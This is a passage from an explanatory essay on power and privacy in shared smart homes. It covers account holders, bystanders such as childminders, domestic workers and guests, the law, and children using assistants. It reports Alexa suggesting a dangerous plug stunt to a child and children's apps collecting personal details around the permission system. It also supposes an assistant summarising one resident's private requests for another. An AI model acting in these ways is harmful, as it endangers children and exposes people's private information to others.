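*Analyzing Usable Security, Privacy, and Safety Through Identity-Based Power Relations* (Geeng, 2022) describes how this happens, drawing on a study that Geeng and Franziska Roesner first published in 2019. They interviewed 18 people from different homes with smart devices and asked them to log any tensions for three weeks. Fourteen people submitted a total of 46 entries.

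Control usually began with setup. Fifteen of the 18 had installed a device themselves, and 14 of those were the only person in their home who had done so. Some had asked their partners first, but others hadn't, often because they thought their partner wasn't interested. One man didn't consult his mother, who lived with him, because it was his house.

Whoever installs a device tends to decide what other residents may do with it. One man used door codes that he could delete at any time, and he objected when his girlfriend gave hers to their cleaner. Geeng suggests she may not have been able to create a new code without his help.

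Besides controlling the assistant, the account holder can learn about other residents from the account's history. One participant discovered that a Google Home kept recordings when the roommate who owned it played everybody's commands aloud. The roommates found this hilarious, but they might not have if the recordings had included something private, such as a question about a medical test. In *Owning and sharing*, Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed nine visitors and ten people who lived with smart speakers. They describe everyone who shares a space with a speaker as an indirect user, who may give away personal data unintentionally.

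Remote access lets people control a device without being in the room. A student's roommate would turn the thermostat off before bed, and the student would turn it back on from her phone. Neither seemed to mind. In another home, a girl sometimes took her 17-year-old brother's speaker when she was angry with him, but he could still lock it remotely, so she always gave it back.

An account holder can keep this control after moving out. When the student moved in, the previous tenant's account was still on the thermostat, and she had to delete it. If Imran and Helen separated and he moved out, he might still be able to watch the living room through the camera until somebody removed his account, which he would be best able to do himself.

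### Pilots and passengers

In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) call the people who introduce new functions to a smart home pilot users, and the people who live with the results passenger users. They conclude from an online survey and one-hour interviews that this division is common in shared homes and affects the habits people form around devices. A home tends to reflect its pilot's values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their own routines.

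For example, one of Geeng's participants taped over his light switches so that the smart lights would always have power. This infuriated his girlfriend, who took about a year to adjust. A parent in another study described a husband who had done the same and moved the family to Alexa. The parent could no longer turn off a light silently when the children fell asleep, and Alexa sometimes couldn't understand the children. After a couple of arguments, the parent gave in to the husband's enthusiasm and wrote, "now I just deal with it".

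People who share speakers also worry about each other. For *Amazon vs. My Brother* (2020), Huang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 21 households. According to a summary by LERSSE, their laboratory, the participants' main concerns were that housemates would see personal information or that the wrong people would use the device. Their main worry about outside organisations was how the company used their data. They took an all-or-nothing approach to both kinds of risk, which the researchers took as a sign that they lacked effective ways to manage it. Residents who can't see the settings have to guess what they allow, and some fears were mistaken. UBC's *Hey Google, are my housemates using my smart speaker?* mentions a participant who worried that a relative could redial a number, although the device had no such feature.

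The best figures on how common these problems are come from Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2022), in *You, Me, and IoT*. They interviewed 13 people and then surveyed 508 in the United States who lived with others and had at least one internet-connected device.

| What respondents reported about connected devices | Share |
|---|---|
| The devices had improved relationships at home | 49% |
| The devices had caused disagreements at home | 23% |
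| People in the household could use them to monitor each other | 40% |
| The respondent had used them to monitor someone | 15% |
| Someone in the household had used them to monitor the respondent | 9% |
| The household had disagreed about who should control them | 12% |

About twice as many people reported better relationships as reported disagreements. They enjoyed sharing music, and some parents got on better with their children because they used a speaker for bedtime reminders instead of nagging.

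More respondents said they had monitored someone than said someone had monitored them. The respondents came from different homes, so the two figures needn't match, and many of those monitored may have been children, who weren't in the survey. But some people may also have been monitored without knowing it. One interviewee, who lived with three roommates, had assumed that the security cameras were only there to scare off burglars. When he found out they were recording, the roommate who had installed them asked him not to tell anybody.

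These percentages don't apply directly to assistants. Three quarters of the respondents had a games console, while only 43% had a home assistant or smart hub. The sample was also fairly young, and people who had got rid of their devices were less likely to be in it.

None of Geeng's participants was particularly worried about the installer's extra power. That is only mildly reassuring, because 16 of the 18 had taken the lead on their home's smart devices, and the researchers tried and failed to recruit the people who lived with them. Small samples can also miss serious problems. If one home in ten had such a problem, a random sample of 18 homes would miss them all about 15% of the time, and a sample of seven would do so about 48% of the time. Interviews are much better at showing how control builds up than how often someone abuses it.

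Most of this research also predates assistants built on language models. More recent work by Zaidi and colleagues describes a man whose wife couldn't change his routine, which suggests that the basic division between account holders and other residents remains. That work also predates Alexa+.

### An app for sharing control

Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, tried to fix some of these problems with a phone app that gave each person the role of administrator, child or guest. Only administrators could change the settings. Administrators could allow someone to use a device only while at home, only while near it, or only when an authorised person was nearby. Someone the app blocked could ask a person with more authority for permission. The app also notified residents when a device changed and tried to show who or what had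 changed it.

Seven households near Seattle, with 19 participants in total, used the app for about a month. Most tried restrictions for a few days and then switched them off. The only household that kept any was a group of roommates who each wanted control of their own bedroom light, and none of them tried to operate another's. People explained that they trusted each other. They also liked being able to turn off a forgotten light from anywhere, which some of the restrictions would have prevented.

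Households that already get on well may have little use for rules about lights. The results are less informative about cameras and voice assistants, because the app couldn't notify residents when those devices were recording. Zeng and Roesner also set out to study cooperative households.

The app didn't remove the imbalance of power, since somebody still had to be the administrator. One woman gave her husband the child role in the app because he had accidentally connected some devices several times. There is no sign that he objected, but he could no longer change the settings himself.

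More precise rules also made the app harder to use. At first, it offered three location settings for each device. Participants wanted to treat people differently, so the researchers changed the app to offer three settings for each person on each device. For a home with five residents and 14 devices, that means 210 options instead of 42. The person willing to work through them is probably the one who already runs the system, and Zeng and Roesner warn that complexity could widen the gap between that person and everyone else.

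A voice assistant can sometimes narrow this gap. Commands spoken to an Amazon Echo bypassed the app's restrictions. This was a security flaw, but one participant used it to let her mother-in-law control the home without creating an account or installing anything. The mother-in-law still had no access to the settings or the history.

### What conversational memory adds

Looking through somebody's requests used to take some effort. A family that makes 40 requests a day produces 1,200 recordings a month, which would take more than three hours to listen to at ten seconds each. Transcripts are quicker to read, but someone still has to search through them. An assistant that can search the same history could answer "What did she ask about today?" in a sentence. Helen might ask that question while making dinner, even though she would never spend three hours listening to her mother's recordings.

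The answer can also reveal something that no single request did. Suppose that over a week Margaret asks about trains to Leeds, the price of one-bedroom flats there and how to redirect her post. Helen could read in a summary that her mother is planning to move out, before Margaret has decided whether to mention it. The summary could also be wrong, since Margaret may be helping a friend or the assistant may have mistaken someone else's voice for hers. Helen could recognise the voice in a recording, but she can't tell from a written summary who was speaking.

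Amazon's descriptions of Alexa+'s memory don't show that the assistant would answer this question about another resident, and a vendor could design an assistant to refuse. The household studies can't show how often people would ask, because their participants used older systems.

Making models better at keeping secrets wouldn't be enough. The office tests described earlier measured whether models kept information from unauthorised people, but Helen is authorised because the history belongs to her account. An assistant that applied its permissions perfectly would tell her what Margaret had asked, unless the permissions specified that Margaret's questions belonged to Margaret.

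Separate accounts can give other residents some privacy. One of Geeng's participants set up Google accounts for himself, his wife and his daughter, and liked that his wife had some privacy, though she relied on him to arrange it.

### Coercive control

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour, such as monitoring, isolating or threatening someone, that one person uses to dominate another's daily life. Home devices can become part of it because an account holder's ordinary powers are also useful to an abuser. For their 2017 paper *End User Security & Privacy Concerns with Smart Homes*, Zeng, Mare and Roesner interviewed 12 people who administered smart homes and three who lived in one that someone else administered. They warned that an administrator could spy on other residents or deny them access to parts of the home.

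Harassment can also look like a fault. Zeng and Roesner cite reports of abusers who operated devices remotely and passed this off as automatic behaviour. If the lights go out, the person at home may not know whether someone used a phone to turn them off, an app malfunctioned or a routine ran as planned. Because of limits in the underlying platform, even Zeng and Roesner's own notifications described some changes only as "Triggered by an automation or manually". An assistant that acts on guesses adds another innocent explanation for such changes.

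An abuser needn't have planned any of this when buying the devices. In many homes, one person sets everything up and the other never learns how it works. This arrangement may be amicable for years, but if the relationship turns abusive, one partner already has the passwords and the other may not know what the devices record.

The household studies don't show how common this is. Geeng's participants described stable and generally trusting relationships, and Zeng and Roesner excluded abusive homes from their study. In Apthorpe and colleagues' survey, 15% of people had monitored someone, but that isn't an estimate of abuse because it could include a parent checking on a baby.

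Some protections work without anyone identifying an abuser. Geeng recommends keeping simple mechanical controls, so that nobody depends on an app to turn on a light. Zeng and Roesner suggest giving basic control to anyone physically near a device, with no login. Both measures would make it harder to deny someone light or heat, but they wouldn't stop monitoring. Telling everybody when a camera is recording or when someone is watching might stop it, although notifications can also be used for monitoring. One of Zeng and Roesner's participants used them to check whether anyone had entered a bedroom.

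Parents have good reasons to want some of the powers that an abuser would misuse. A hostile administrator could also override restrictions meant to protect other residents. Zeng and Roesner leave this problem open and acknowledge that their app wouldn't give adequate protection.

Changing a password or unplugging a camera can alert an abuser. Someone in this position may be safer speaking to a domestic abuse organisation first, from a phone or computer that the abuser can't check.

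### Is the buyer entitled to control?

The usual defence of the account holder starts from the purchase:

1. Helen bought the speaker, so she owns it.
2. Owners may decide how other people use their property.
3. Managing the account, including its history and permissions, is part of deciding how people use the speaker.
4. Anyone who dislikes her decisions can leave the speaker alone.

Helen is therefore entitled to manage the account as she likes.

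It isn't always clear who the owner is. Helen may have bought the speaker with money she shares with Imran, and in the student's flat the landlord had installed the thermostat. But if Helen paid for the speaker herself, many people would accept that this gives her some priority. In one house in Geeng's study, the roommates all used an Amazon speaker but agreed that its owner came first because she had paid for it.

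That works for music. It is less convincing when the speaker controls the heating, because Margaret lives in the house too.

The third premise combines two different rights. Helen may be entitled to decide whether her mother, Margaret, uses the speaker, but it doesn't follow that she may read what Margaret asked it. Nobody thinks that owning the kitchen table entitles Helen to a transcript of what Margaret says there.

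Margaret's dependence on the household undermines the fourth premise. She can stop talking to the speaker, but she can't stop using the lights and heating it controls, and it could still record her if it activates by mistake. To avoid it completely, she would have to leave her home. The parent with the taped-over switches couldn't ignore the new system either.

Safety is a reason to limit the owner's power even where all four premises hold. Secretly watching another adult or locking them out can do so much harm that paying for the equipment isn't enough to justify it. A landlord may own a flat and everything in it, for example, but that doesn't justify secretly watching the tenant. Zeng and colleagues came across residents who hadn't known that cameras were sending automatic notifications to their landlord.

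Under this argument, Helen can still refuse charges to her own card, cancel the subscription, return the speaker and insist that Adam doesn't break it, none of which requires Margaret's history.

### Families that want one person in charge

Many families would find this discussion overblown. Somebody has to update the devices and work out why the heating didn't come on, and the others may be glad to leave that to someone else. Margaret might not want another password. If everyone is happy for Helen to manage the speaker, forcing them all to share the job would only create work.

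There is good evidence that families can settle this themselves. For *It becomes more of an abstract idea, this privacy* (2023), Kraemer, Chalhoub and colleagues followed six families in a small British city for at least six months each as they installed and used smart devices. The families usually dealt with privacy as part of other everyday concerns. Kraemer and colleagues argue that families use roles and rules more to explain how they live together than to determine it, and criticise products whose fixed permissions prevent people from changing roles as they go along.

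They wanted to learn from families that manage well, so their study can't show what happens in families that don't. Consent is also hard to judge when the person in charge is the one describing it. One man in Geeng's study called his partner "a passive person" who didn't care much about the smart home. He may have been right, but the researchers didn't hear from her.

In two families in Apthorpe and colleagues' survey, one partner brought in the technology, and whether the other could refuse it depended on the marriage. One buyer returned an Amazon Echo because it made their wife nervous, so she could in effect veto it without holding an account. In the family with the taped-over switches, the husband went ahead despite the rest of the family's objections.

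A family can therefore reasonably put one person in charge, provided that the others can change their minds and someone else can take over. Several of Geeng's participants lived with people who relied on them to fix the devices. If Helen spent a month in hospital, Imran would need to be able to change the kitchen speaker's routines without her password, and Margaret to turn up the heating.

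## Visitors, domestic workers and neighbours who never agreed

Imran and Margaret can at least ask Helen to share control of the kitchen speaker. Dorota, the childminder, is in a weaker position. She spends every weekday afternoon within range of the speaker, has never seen its settings, and would have to take any complaint to the people who pay her.

### Who counts as a bystander

*Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 papers about people like Dorota. Its definition of bystanders includes residents who have no active control over a device's privacy settings or data collection. Someone can therefore be a bystander to one device but not another, as Imran is in the kitchen but not in the living room.

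They also group bystanders by their relationship to the home:

- Visiting bystanders don't live there. They include friends, relatives, couriers, holiday tenants, and childminders or cleaners who go home after work.
- Live-in bystanders are long-term residents without control of the device, such as Margaret, whose problems with the account holder came up earlier. Live-in domestic workers also belong here, and have the added worry of devices near their bedrooms and in their time off.
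- Uninvolved bystanders have no dealings with the household when a device records them. They are mostly neighbours and people walking past.

Someone who phones Dorota at work doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. He may be in another city, but the smart speaker can pick up his voice if she puts the call on loudspeaker. *I would have to evaluate their objections* (Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) raised a similar possibility with video calls, though none of the study's participants mentioned it.

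### A phone call in the kitchen

Suppose a clinic calls Dorota with a test result while Leila is eating. Dorota repeats part of the result aloud, and the speaker mistakes a word for its wake word and records the next ten seconds. The recording goes to the retailer, and a transcript appears in Helen's history.

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes Dorota's situation better than saying she gave up her privacy by talking in somebody else's kitchen. The theory holds that information moves between people in settings with their own norms, and that a transfer respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Information is therefore not simply private or public. Nissenbaum describes each transfer by five parts.

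| Part | The clinic's call | The speaker's recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | Helen's speaker |
| Recipient | Dorota | The retailer, then Helen |
| Subject | Dorota | Dorota |
| Type of information | A medical result | A medical result, and the sound of her voice |
| Condition of transfer | The clinic keeps the result confidential | The transfer is automatic, and Dorota neither knows nor agrees |

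The recording is still about Dorota and contains her test result, but it has reached her employer without any promise of confidentiality, and that is enough to break the norm. Margaret might have overheard the call too, but most people keep such things to themselves. She would probably have forgotten the details by the weekend, whereas Helen can search a transcript months later.

Some information about Dorota's afternoon should reach Helen. If Leila falls off a chair, any parent would expect the childminder to tell them, so the theory doesn't count every transfer to an employer as a violation. But a false activation records whatever is happening at the time, whether that is a fall or a conversation about a test result.

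Contextual integrity works best when people agree about the norms, and few norms are settled for kitchens with devices that can record. Some customs are also bad. Where most employers film their domestic workers, for example, one more camera follows local practice. Nissenbaum asks whether a custom serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting. The question is reasonable, but Helen and Dorota could still answer it differently.

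### Studies of users, guests and owners

*Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) compared 17 smart speaker users with 17 people who had considered buying one and decided against it. The users kept a diary for a week before an interview at home. Nine of the non-users didn't think a speaker would be useful enough, and the other eight objected on privacy grounds. Those eight still couldn't keep speakers out of their friends' homes.

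The users gave little thought to their guests' privacy. None mentioned privacy as a reason for where they had put the speaker, and 15 had chosen a central spot. Seven had visitors who used the speaker. One user checked the recordings to find out what house sitters had asked while he was away, which he admitted was "a little voyeuristic".

That study took place in one part of the United States in 2017, and nearly all of its users had set up their own speakers. In the British interviews by Meng and colleagues, mostly with students and young professionals, visitors and residents had similar worries about constant monitoring and companies' use of their data. Residents who used a speaker regularly didn't understand it any better than visitors did.

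Visitors also wanted to respect the owner but weren't sure what they could properly do with someone else's speaker. Meng and colleagues describe an unwritten etiquette, based on trust, that helps people manage these boundaries. It may keep a guest from ordering things on the host's account, but a guest may also be too polite to ask the host to turn the speaker off.

Cobb and colleagues provide better figures. After holding five focus groups with 21 people, they surveyed 386 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and race. In the survey, 91% had come across someone else's smart device, and 81% had come across someone else's voice assistant. Among people who went into other people's homes for work, 63% had seen a device there.

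Most people in the survey didn't mind the devices. Across all the situations, they disliked a device's presence 20% of the time and strongly disliked it 9% of the time. They were less happy about cameras and voice assistants than about appliances, and slightly more positive about devices in homes they entered for work than about devices in their own homes.

That is a reason not to assume that Dorota is unhappy. About two thirds of the respondents never worked in other people's homes and had to imagine it. This doesn't obviously explain the result, because people who had seen a device in a given situation tended to be more positive than those imagining one. The people who had seen one may have got used to the devices, or those who minded most may have avoided such homes. The survey also covered every kind of work in a home, including deliveries and pest control, so it isn't a good guide to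 how someone feels after spending every afternoon in the same kitchen.

### Friends can object more easily than employees

Cobb and colleagues also asked people to take the owner's side. Would they turn off or move a device if it made somebody uncomfortable?

| Who is uncomfortable | Yes | No | It depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone they live with | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| A visiting friend or relative | 65% | 26% | 9% |
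| Someone working in their home | 36% | 52% | 12% |
| A neighbour | 29% | 55% | 16% |

Respondents gave much more weight to a friend's discomfort than to a domestic worker's. Older respondents were less willing than younger ones to accommodate workers, but age made no clear difference to respondents' willingness to accommodate the other groups.

Many of those who answered "it depends" wanted to hear the person's reasons first. To explain why she wants the speaker off during her call, Dorota might have to tell Helen about the test. One focus group participant worried that "you become suspicious just by you voicing your privacy concerns".

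Friends don't always ask either, and Saqib and colleagues report that guests often keep quiet to avoid straining the relationship. In Cobb and colleagues' survey, 33 people described muting, unplugging or covering a device in their own home, but only six had done so at a friend's or relative's home. Only six had tried to negotiate with anyone about a device. The owners' stated willingness is therefore evidence of what might happen if more people asked, rather than of what happens now.

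Speaking up can be awkward for a guest, but a domestic worker may risk her income. Julia Bernd, a co-author of the review, and other colleagues studied this among female nannies in the United States. According to Saqib and colleagues, the nannies worried mainly about monitoring by their employers, such as a baby camera that could lead to constant surveillance and micromanagement. Bernd's team also found a problem with consent, since employers could treat a nanny as having agreed because she signed a contract or kept working after they told her about a camera.

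Immigration status can change which risk matters most. The review also describes a British study in which female migrant domestic workers worried most about government surveillance, then about scams and harassment, and then about their employers. If she is recorded, such a worker may worry more that her employer could threaten to report her than about what the employer thinks of her cleaning.

The most severe cases come from Jordan and mostly involve cameras. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compares 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025, including 16 with returning participants. The interviewees were employers, domestic workers, officials, lawyers and activists. "Nobody asked me... the camera was just there," one worker said. Another said, "I cannot say anything." Under Jordan's sponsorship system, a migrant domestic worker can't resign,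 change employer or leave the country without the employer's written approval.

Jordan introduced a data protection law in 2023, between the two rounds of interviews. In 2022 employers mostly justified their cameras as a safety measure. By 2025 they often appealed to the law instead, and one pointed out that it "does not say we cannot use cameras". Albayaydh and colleagues call this a compliance paradox, because a law meant to protect privacy gave employers a new way to defend monitoring. The interviews are good evidence that employers use this argument, but not that the law led to more monitoring, because smart devices also became more common over the same three years.

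Dorota has far more freedom than those workers because she can quit. But leaving a job is a big sacrifice to avoid an occasional recording, so her staying doesn't show that she accepts being recorded.

Recordings can also protect a worker. If Helen accused Dorota of leaving Leila alone, a recording might clear her, if she could get it. Automatic deletion, which researchers often recommend for bystanders' privacy, could destroy that evidence. Bernd's team suggested giving nannies limited access to camera feeds so they could watch the children. Similar access to recordings of herself might help Dorota in a dispute.

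### Does coming in mean agreeing?

Guests accept a host's house rules, such as taking off their shoes or putting up with the dog, and anyone who dislikes dogs can suggest meeting in a café. Entering a house with a smart speaker is a similar kind of agreement only if the visitor knows about the device, could reasonably have stayed away, and, by staying, accepts whatever happens to the recordings later.

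Visitors are less likely to notice an assistant than a dog, because smart speakers are designed to blend in with the furniture and a tablet running an assistant looks like any other tablet. *How to Respect Bystanders' Privacy in Smart Homes* (2024), a study based on three design workshops with ten people, starts from the observation that guests are often unaware of the devices around them. One of Cobb and colleagues' participants had noticed sensors all over a house but didn't know what they were. Blind visitors can't look around for devices. Helen could solve much of this by telling visitors about the devices when they arrive, so their lack of awareness isn't a reason to ban speakers.

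A real alternative is harder to provide. Helen's friends can meet her in the café, but Dorota can't look after Leila there every afternoon. Even people with less at stake can find it hard to refuse. A former delivery driver in one of Cobb and colleagues' focus groups said customers had asked him to look up so their cameras could see his face. He could have refused, but he was at work and they were his customers.

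Even a guest who knows about the speaker and is free to leave can't know what will happen to the recordings. Helen might play them back next month. The vendor might change what it stores, as Amazon did in March 2025, or its staff might misuse them. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case with Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, after finding that employees and contractors could view customers' videos without consent and that some had downloaded them for their own use. Better software may also extract more from an old recording than was possible when it was made.

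If a friend asks the speaker for a song, it is reasonable to treat that as implied consent to the vendor processing the request. It is much less reasonable to treat it as consent to Helen listening to the request later, and there is no good reason to extend it to something the friend said to somebody else.

### What the law asks of a household

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them, including the right to see it and, in many cases, to have it erased. The regulation does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, keeping an address book or filming a birthday party would create legal duties. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) notes that the exemption may apply when an assistant records a household's guests.

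The exemption helps Helen but not the retailer, because the GDPR still covers companies that provide the means for household processing. The exemption also has limits. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had a security camera that also filmed the street. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the law that preceded the GDPR, that this was not a purely household activity.

A British court reached a similar practical result in 2021 when it sided with Mary Fairhurst, whose neighbour's Ring cameras had captured images and sound from her property. According to Liu and colleagues, the judge found the coverage excessive and noted that the devices could record sound up to 20 metres away.

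Both cases involved recording beyond the owner's property, so they help neighbours more than childminders. It is less clear whether recording a paid worker inside the home counts as a purely household activity. Her employment is a reason to think it doesn't, especially if the employer uses the recordings to check her work.

Visitors may also struggle to find anyone who will answer a request to see or delete a recording. The GDPR places most duties on the controller, who decides why and how to use the data, and fewer on a processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. Liu and colleagues report that Ring treats the device's owner as the controller and itself as only a processor. If the household exemption then releases the owner from the controller's duties, neither may accept responsibility.

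US federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one party to it consents, while some states require everyone's consent. When Dorota asks the speaker a question, the vendor can argue that she is talking to its service. But neither Helen nor the retailer takes part in Dorota's call with the clinic, so even the weaker federal rule seems to require consent from Dorota or the clinic.

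The federal ban covers only intentional interception, though, and a false activation looks like an accident. It is harder to say whether a vendor can keep calling these recordings accidental when it knows its devices regularly make them. Dorota would have to discover the recording before she could raise that question.

### What vendors' policies and apps offer bystanders

Vendors could fill some of these gaps themselves, but two recent studies suggest that most don't. The studies looked at cameras, doorbells, locks and appliances rather than conversational assistants.

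Liu and colleagues examined the privacy policies of 20 leading doorbell and camera brands. All 20 explained what data they collected, how they stored and shared it, what control the owner had, and which privacy laws they followed. Eleven clearly acknowledged that their devices might record bystanders, five did so partly, and four didn't. (Liu and colleagues describe the policies that mention bystanders as a minority, but their table lists 11.) An earlier study found that only two of 17 manufacturers' policies mentioned bystanders, so companies may be paying more attention to them, though the two samples aren't directly comparable.

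Companies that acknowledged bystanders did little to protect them. No brand fully met the study's standard, which required practical ways to inform bystanders and let them object or seek redress. Eight partly met it, and 12 didn't meet it at all. Many companies left this to their customers. Google's policy for its Nest cameras makes the owner responsible for following the law, which may mean putting up a notice or getting visitors' explicit consent. EZVIZ has customers guarantee that anyone whose information they submit has agreed to it. Liu and colleagues found that companies gave customers few practical instructions for doing this.

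He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps*, read the privacy policies of 49 smart home apps, worked through the apps' privacy settings and compared the two. They started with 122 apps found in Apple's Chinese app store in January 2025 and removed those that were out of date, had few ratings or didn't meet their other criteria. The remaining 49 came from companies based in mainland China, and 36 of them could operate cameras and 27 could control door locks.

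Most of the apps nominally followed national rules. But He and colleagues found no explicit recognition, for any type of device, that bystanders have their own data rights, and no privacy controls designed for them. They argue that the principles of China's main privacy law should protect anyone whose voice, image or routine a device captures, not only registered users.

A camera's main purpose is to record, and people often buy one to watch visitors. An assistant records visitors mainly as a side effect, so its vendor should find it easier to protect them without making the product less useful. Neither study shows whether vendors have done so. But Amazon owns Ring and Google owns Nest, so at least two of the companies behind major assistants already know about the problem.

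### Lights, guest modes and mute buttons

The bystander review also used major manufacturers' web pages to check how far researchers' proposals had reached their products. Lights and beeps that signal recording were very common, and many devices had a microphone switch or a camera cover. Saqib and colleagues found no uptake of apps that show visitors which devices are in a home, or of tools for negotiating privacy settings with the owner.

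Suppose Leila has left the tablet on the kitchen table and the living-room door is open. All three of the family's assistants can then hear Dorota's call, so she needs protection from three vendors.

Lights would help Dorota only if she was looking at them and knew what they meant. The Echo's blue light shows it is recording, but an orange light on Google's speakers means the microphone is off. People also confuse "off" with "standby", according to the review, and an owner can cover a light with tape. Even a light she understands comes on only after the recording has started.

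Guest modes do more, such as the one Google introduced for Google Assistant, which stops the speaker from saving people's requests to the account or using them to personalise it. Anyone can turn it on by voice, so a house sitter could have kept his questions from a curious owner without asking permission, but anyone can also turn it off. It wasn't available in every language or country, and a household that has moved to Gemini for Home would need to check that it still works. Even if it does, it would protect Dorota only from the living-room display, since the kitchen speaker and the tablet come from other vendors.

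A device could instead switch to guest mode whenever it detected an unfamiliar voice. Dorota would then not have to remember a command, but the device would have to analyse her voice before it could switch.

A physical mute switch does not depend on recognition and also prevents false activations. But of the 17 users in Lau and colleagues' study, 11 knew about the mute button and only two used it. One of the two used it mainly to stop a child from playing with the speaker, and both doubted that it turned the microphone off. When the researchers asked how they would stop the speaker from listening, nine users first thought of unplugging it, one of them explaining, "I understand how electricity works".

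With several devices, Dorota is also more likely to miss one. If she remembers each device 90% of the time, independently of the others, she will silence all three only 73% of the time. If she forgets to turn the kitchen speaker back on, Margaret may later call out to a device that can't hear her. All of this assumes that Dorota feels free to touch her employers' equipment.

Helen and Imran could do most of this work for her. They could tell Dorota about the devices before she accepts the job, which would give her a better chance to object or look elsewhere. In Cobb and colleagues' survey, 70% of people thought it very important to know when a device was present, and 73% to know what data it was collecting.

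Because Dorota's hours are regular, Helen could also put the kitchen speaker on a plug-in timer that cuts its power each weekday afternoon. This would work for any vendor's speaker that has no battery, but not for the tablet. Margaret would need ordinary switches for the lights and heating during those hours. Leila couldn't talk to the speaker while Dorota was looking after her, though Helen might not mind that.

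## Children as users and as subjects of recording

Leila would probably mind, because she asks the kitchen speaker for jokes, songs and animal facts most afternoons. The speaker records her requests, and its vendor earns money if she asks for a toy and Helen gives in and buys it. So Leila is a user, a person on the recording and a target of persuasion, often at the same time.

| The child's role | What can go wrong | Safeguard | What a parent's consent settles |
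|---|---|---|---|
| User | Leila hears something frightening or dangerous, or orders something | Limits on answers and actions that suit her age | Which topics and purchases the family allows, but not whether the limits work |
| Person recorded | The vendor keeps her voice for years, or a relative plays it back | Little collection, early deletion and few listeners | Whether the vendor may collect the recording, but not Leila's privacy from her parents |
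| Target of persuasion | The assistant makes her want a product or keeps her talking | No paid suggestions and no pressure to stay | Very little, because Helen's agreement doesn't help Leila recognise a sales pitch |

Helen also can't consent for Leila's school friends, who talk to the speaker when they come to play.

### How many children use AI

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and technology, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one, as had 73% of 13-year-olds. Only 15% of users aged 9 to 12 and 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed it a lot, perhaps because they think of chatbots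 as a tool.

A second survey, by the mental health charity JED Foundation, covered 5,500 schoolchildren in the same age range. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 90% had used a chatbot. Nearly two thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or help with feelings such as stress and loneliness. Those who turned to AI in distress reported worse mental health, but the survey can't show whether AI use made them feel worse or feeling worse led them to AI.

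Both surveys asked about chatbots, so they describe Adam and the tablet better than Leila and the kitchen speaker.

### What children think a toy remembers

McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues (2017), in *Toys that Listen*, watched nine children aged six to ten play with two internet-connected toys and interviewed the children and their parents separately. Hello Barbie chose from prepared replies, while CogniToys Dino, a toy dinosaur, tried to answer whatever a child asked.

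When the researchers asked children whether they would tell the toy a secret, four said no, three said maybe and two said yes. Four children were sure their parents couldn't hear what they told it, and another thought they probably couldn't. One six-year-old boy believed the toy remembered what he said but would still have told it a secret. When his parent explained that everything he told the toy would end up on the computer, he said, "That's pretty scary."

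The child understood that the doll had a memory, but not who else could use what it stored. He wouldn't have learned this from a recording light. In terms of contextual integrity, he expected his words to stay between him and the doll.

All nine parents wanted parental controls, but every one of them pressed the "I give permission" button in the Hello Barbie setup email without commenting on what it allowed. The button covered both recording and play. When one parent later revoked her permission, the doll stopped working within a minute. Because parents had to accept both or neither, their consent is a poor guide to what they thought about recording.

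The parents disagreed about whether they would listen to their children's recordings. One liked that she could discuss anything inappropriate, though she would have preferred an alert to searching through the recordings. Another found listening "creepy" and couldn't see why she would want to do it. None would have shared the recordings on social media. With only nine families, all from the Seattle area, the study can't establish how common these views are. The toys are long out of date, but a child could just as easily make the boy's mistake with a newer device.

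### What assistants and toys have told children

In December 2021 a ten-year-old American girl, with her mother in the room, asked an Echo for a challenge. Alexa suggested touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug, a dangerous stunt it had taken from a web page. Amazon told BBC News that it had fixed the error.

Amazon sets stricter rules for Alexa apps in its children's category. *SkillBot* (Le, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested how well those rules worked, using a program that held text conversations with 3,434 children's apps and followed up their replies. It identified 28 risky apps (0.8%). Eight contained inappropriate content, and 20 asked for personal details such as a name, age or birthday. In two of the 28, the problem appeared only 11 steps into a conversation.

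None of the 20 apps that asked for details requested permission through Alexa's system. That system protects information stored in the account, but an app could get around it by asking the child.

A child could also open the wrong app. Le and colleagues found 581 spoken commands that belonged to both a children's app and one for general users. One was "Start human body quiz", which belonged to both a children's app and a game marked as having mature content. When they tried the commands, Alexa opened the general app in 157 cases (27%), and in another 367 it opened an app not associated with the command.

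Parental controls would have prevented some of this, but few families used them. Le and colleagues surveyed 232 American parents with an Echo and a child under 13. About 92% said their children used the Echo, yet only 27 parents had bought the children's model, which has the controls on by default. About three quarters knew that Alexa had parental controls, and 29% of those, or about 22% of all the parents surveyed, used them. The controls also inconvenienced adults, who had to approve their own apps one by one or keep switching the controls off and on.

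These apps mostly followed scripts, which a patient tester could explore. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so passing a test once is weaker evidence that it is safe. Some of the most recent child-focused tests of these models involve toys.

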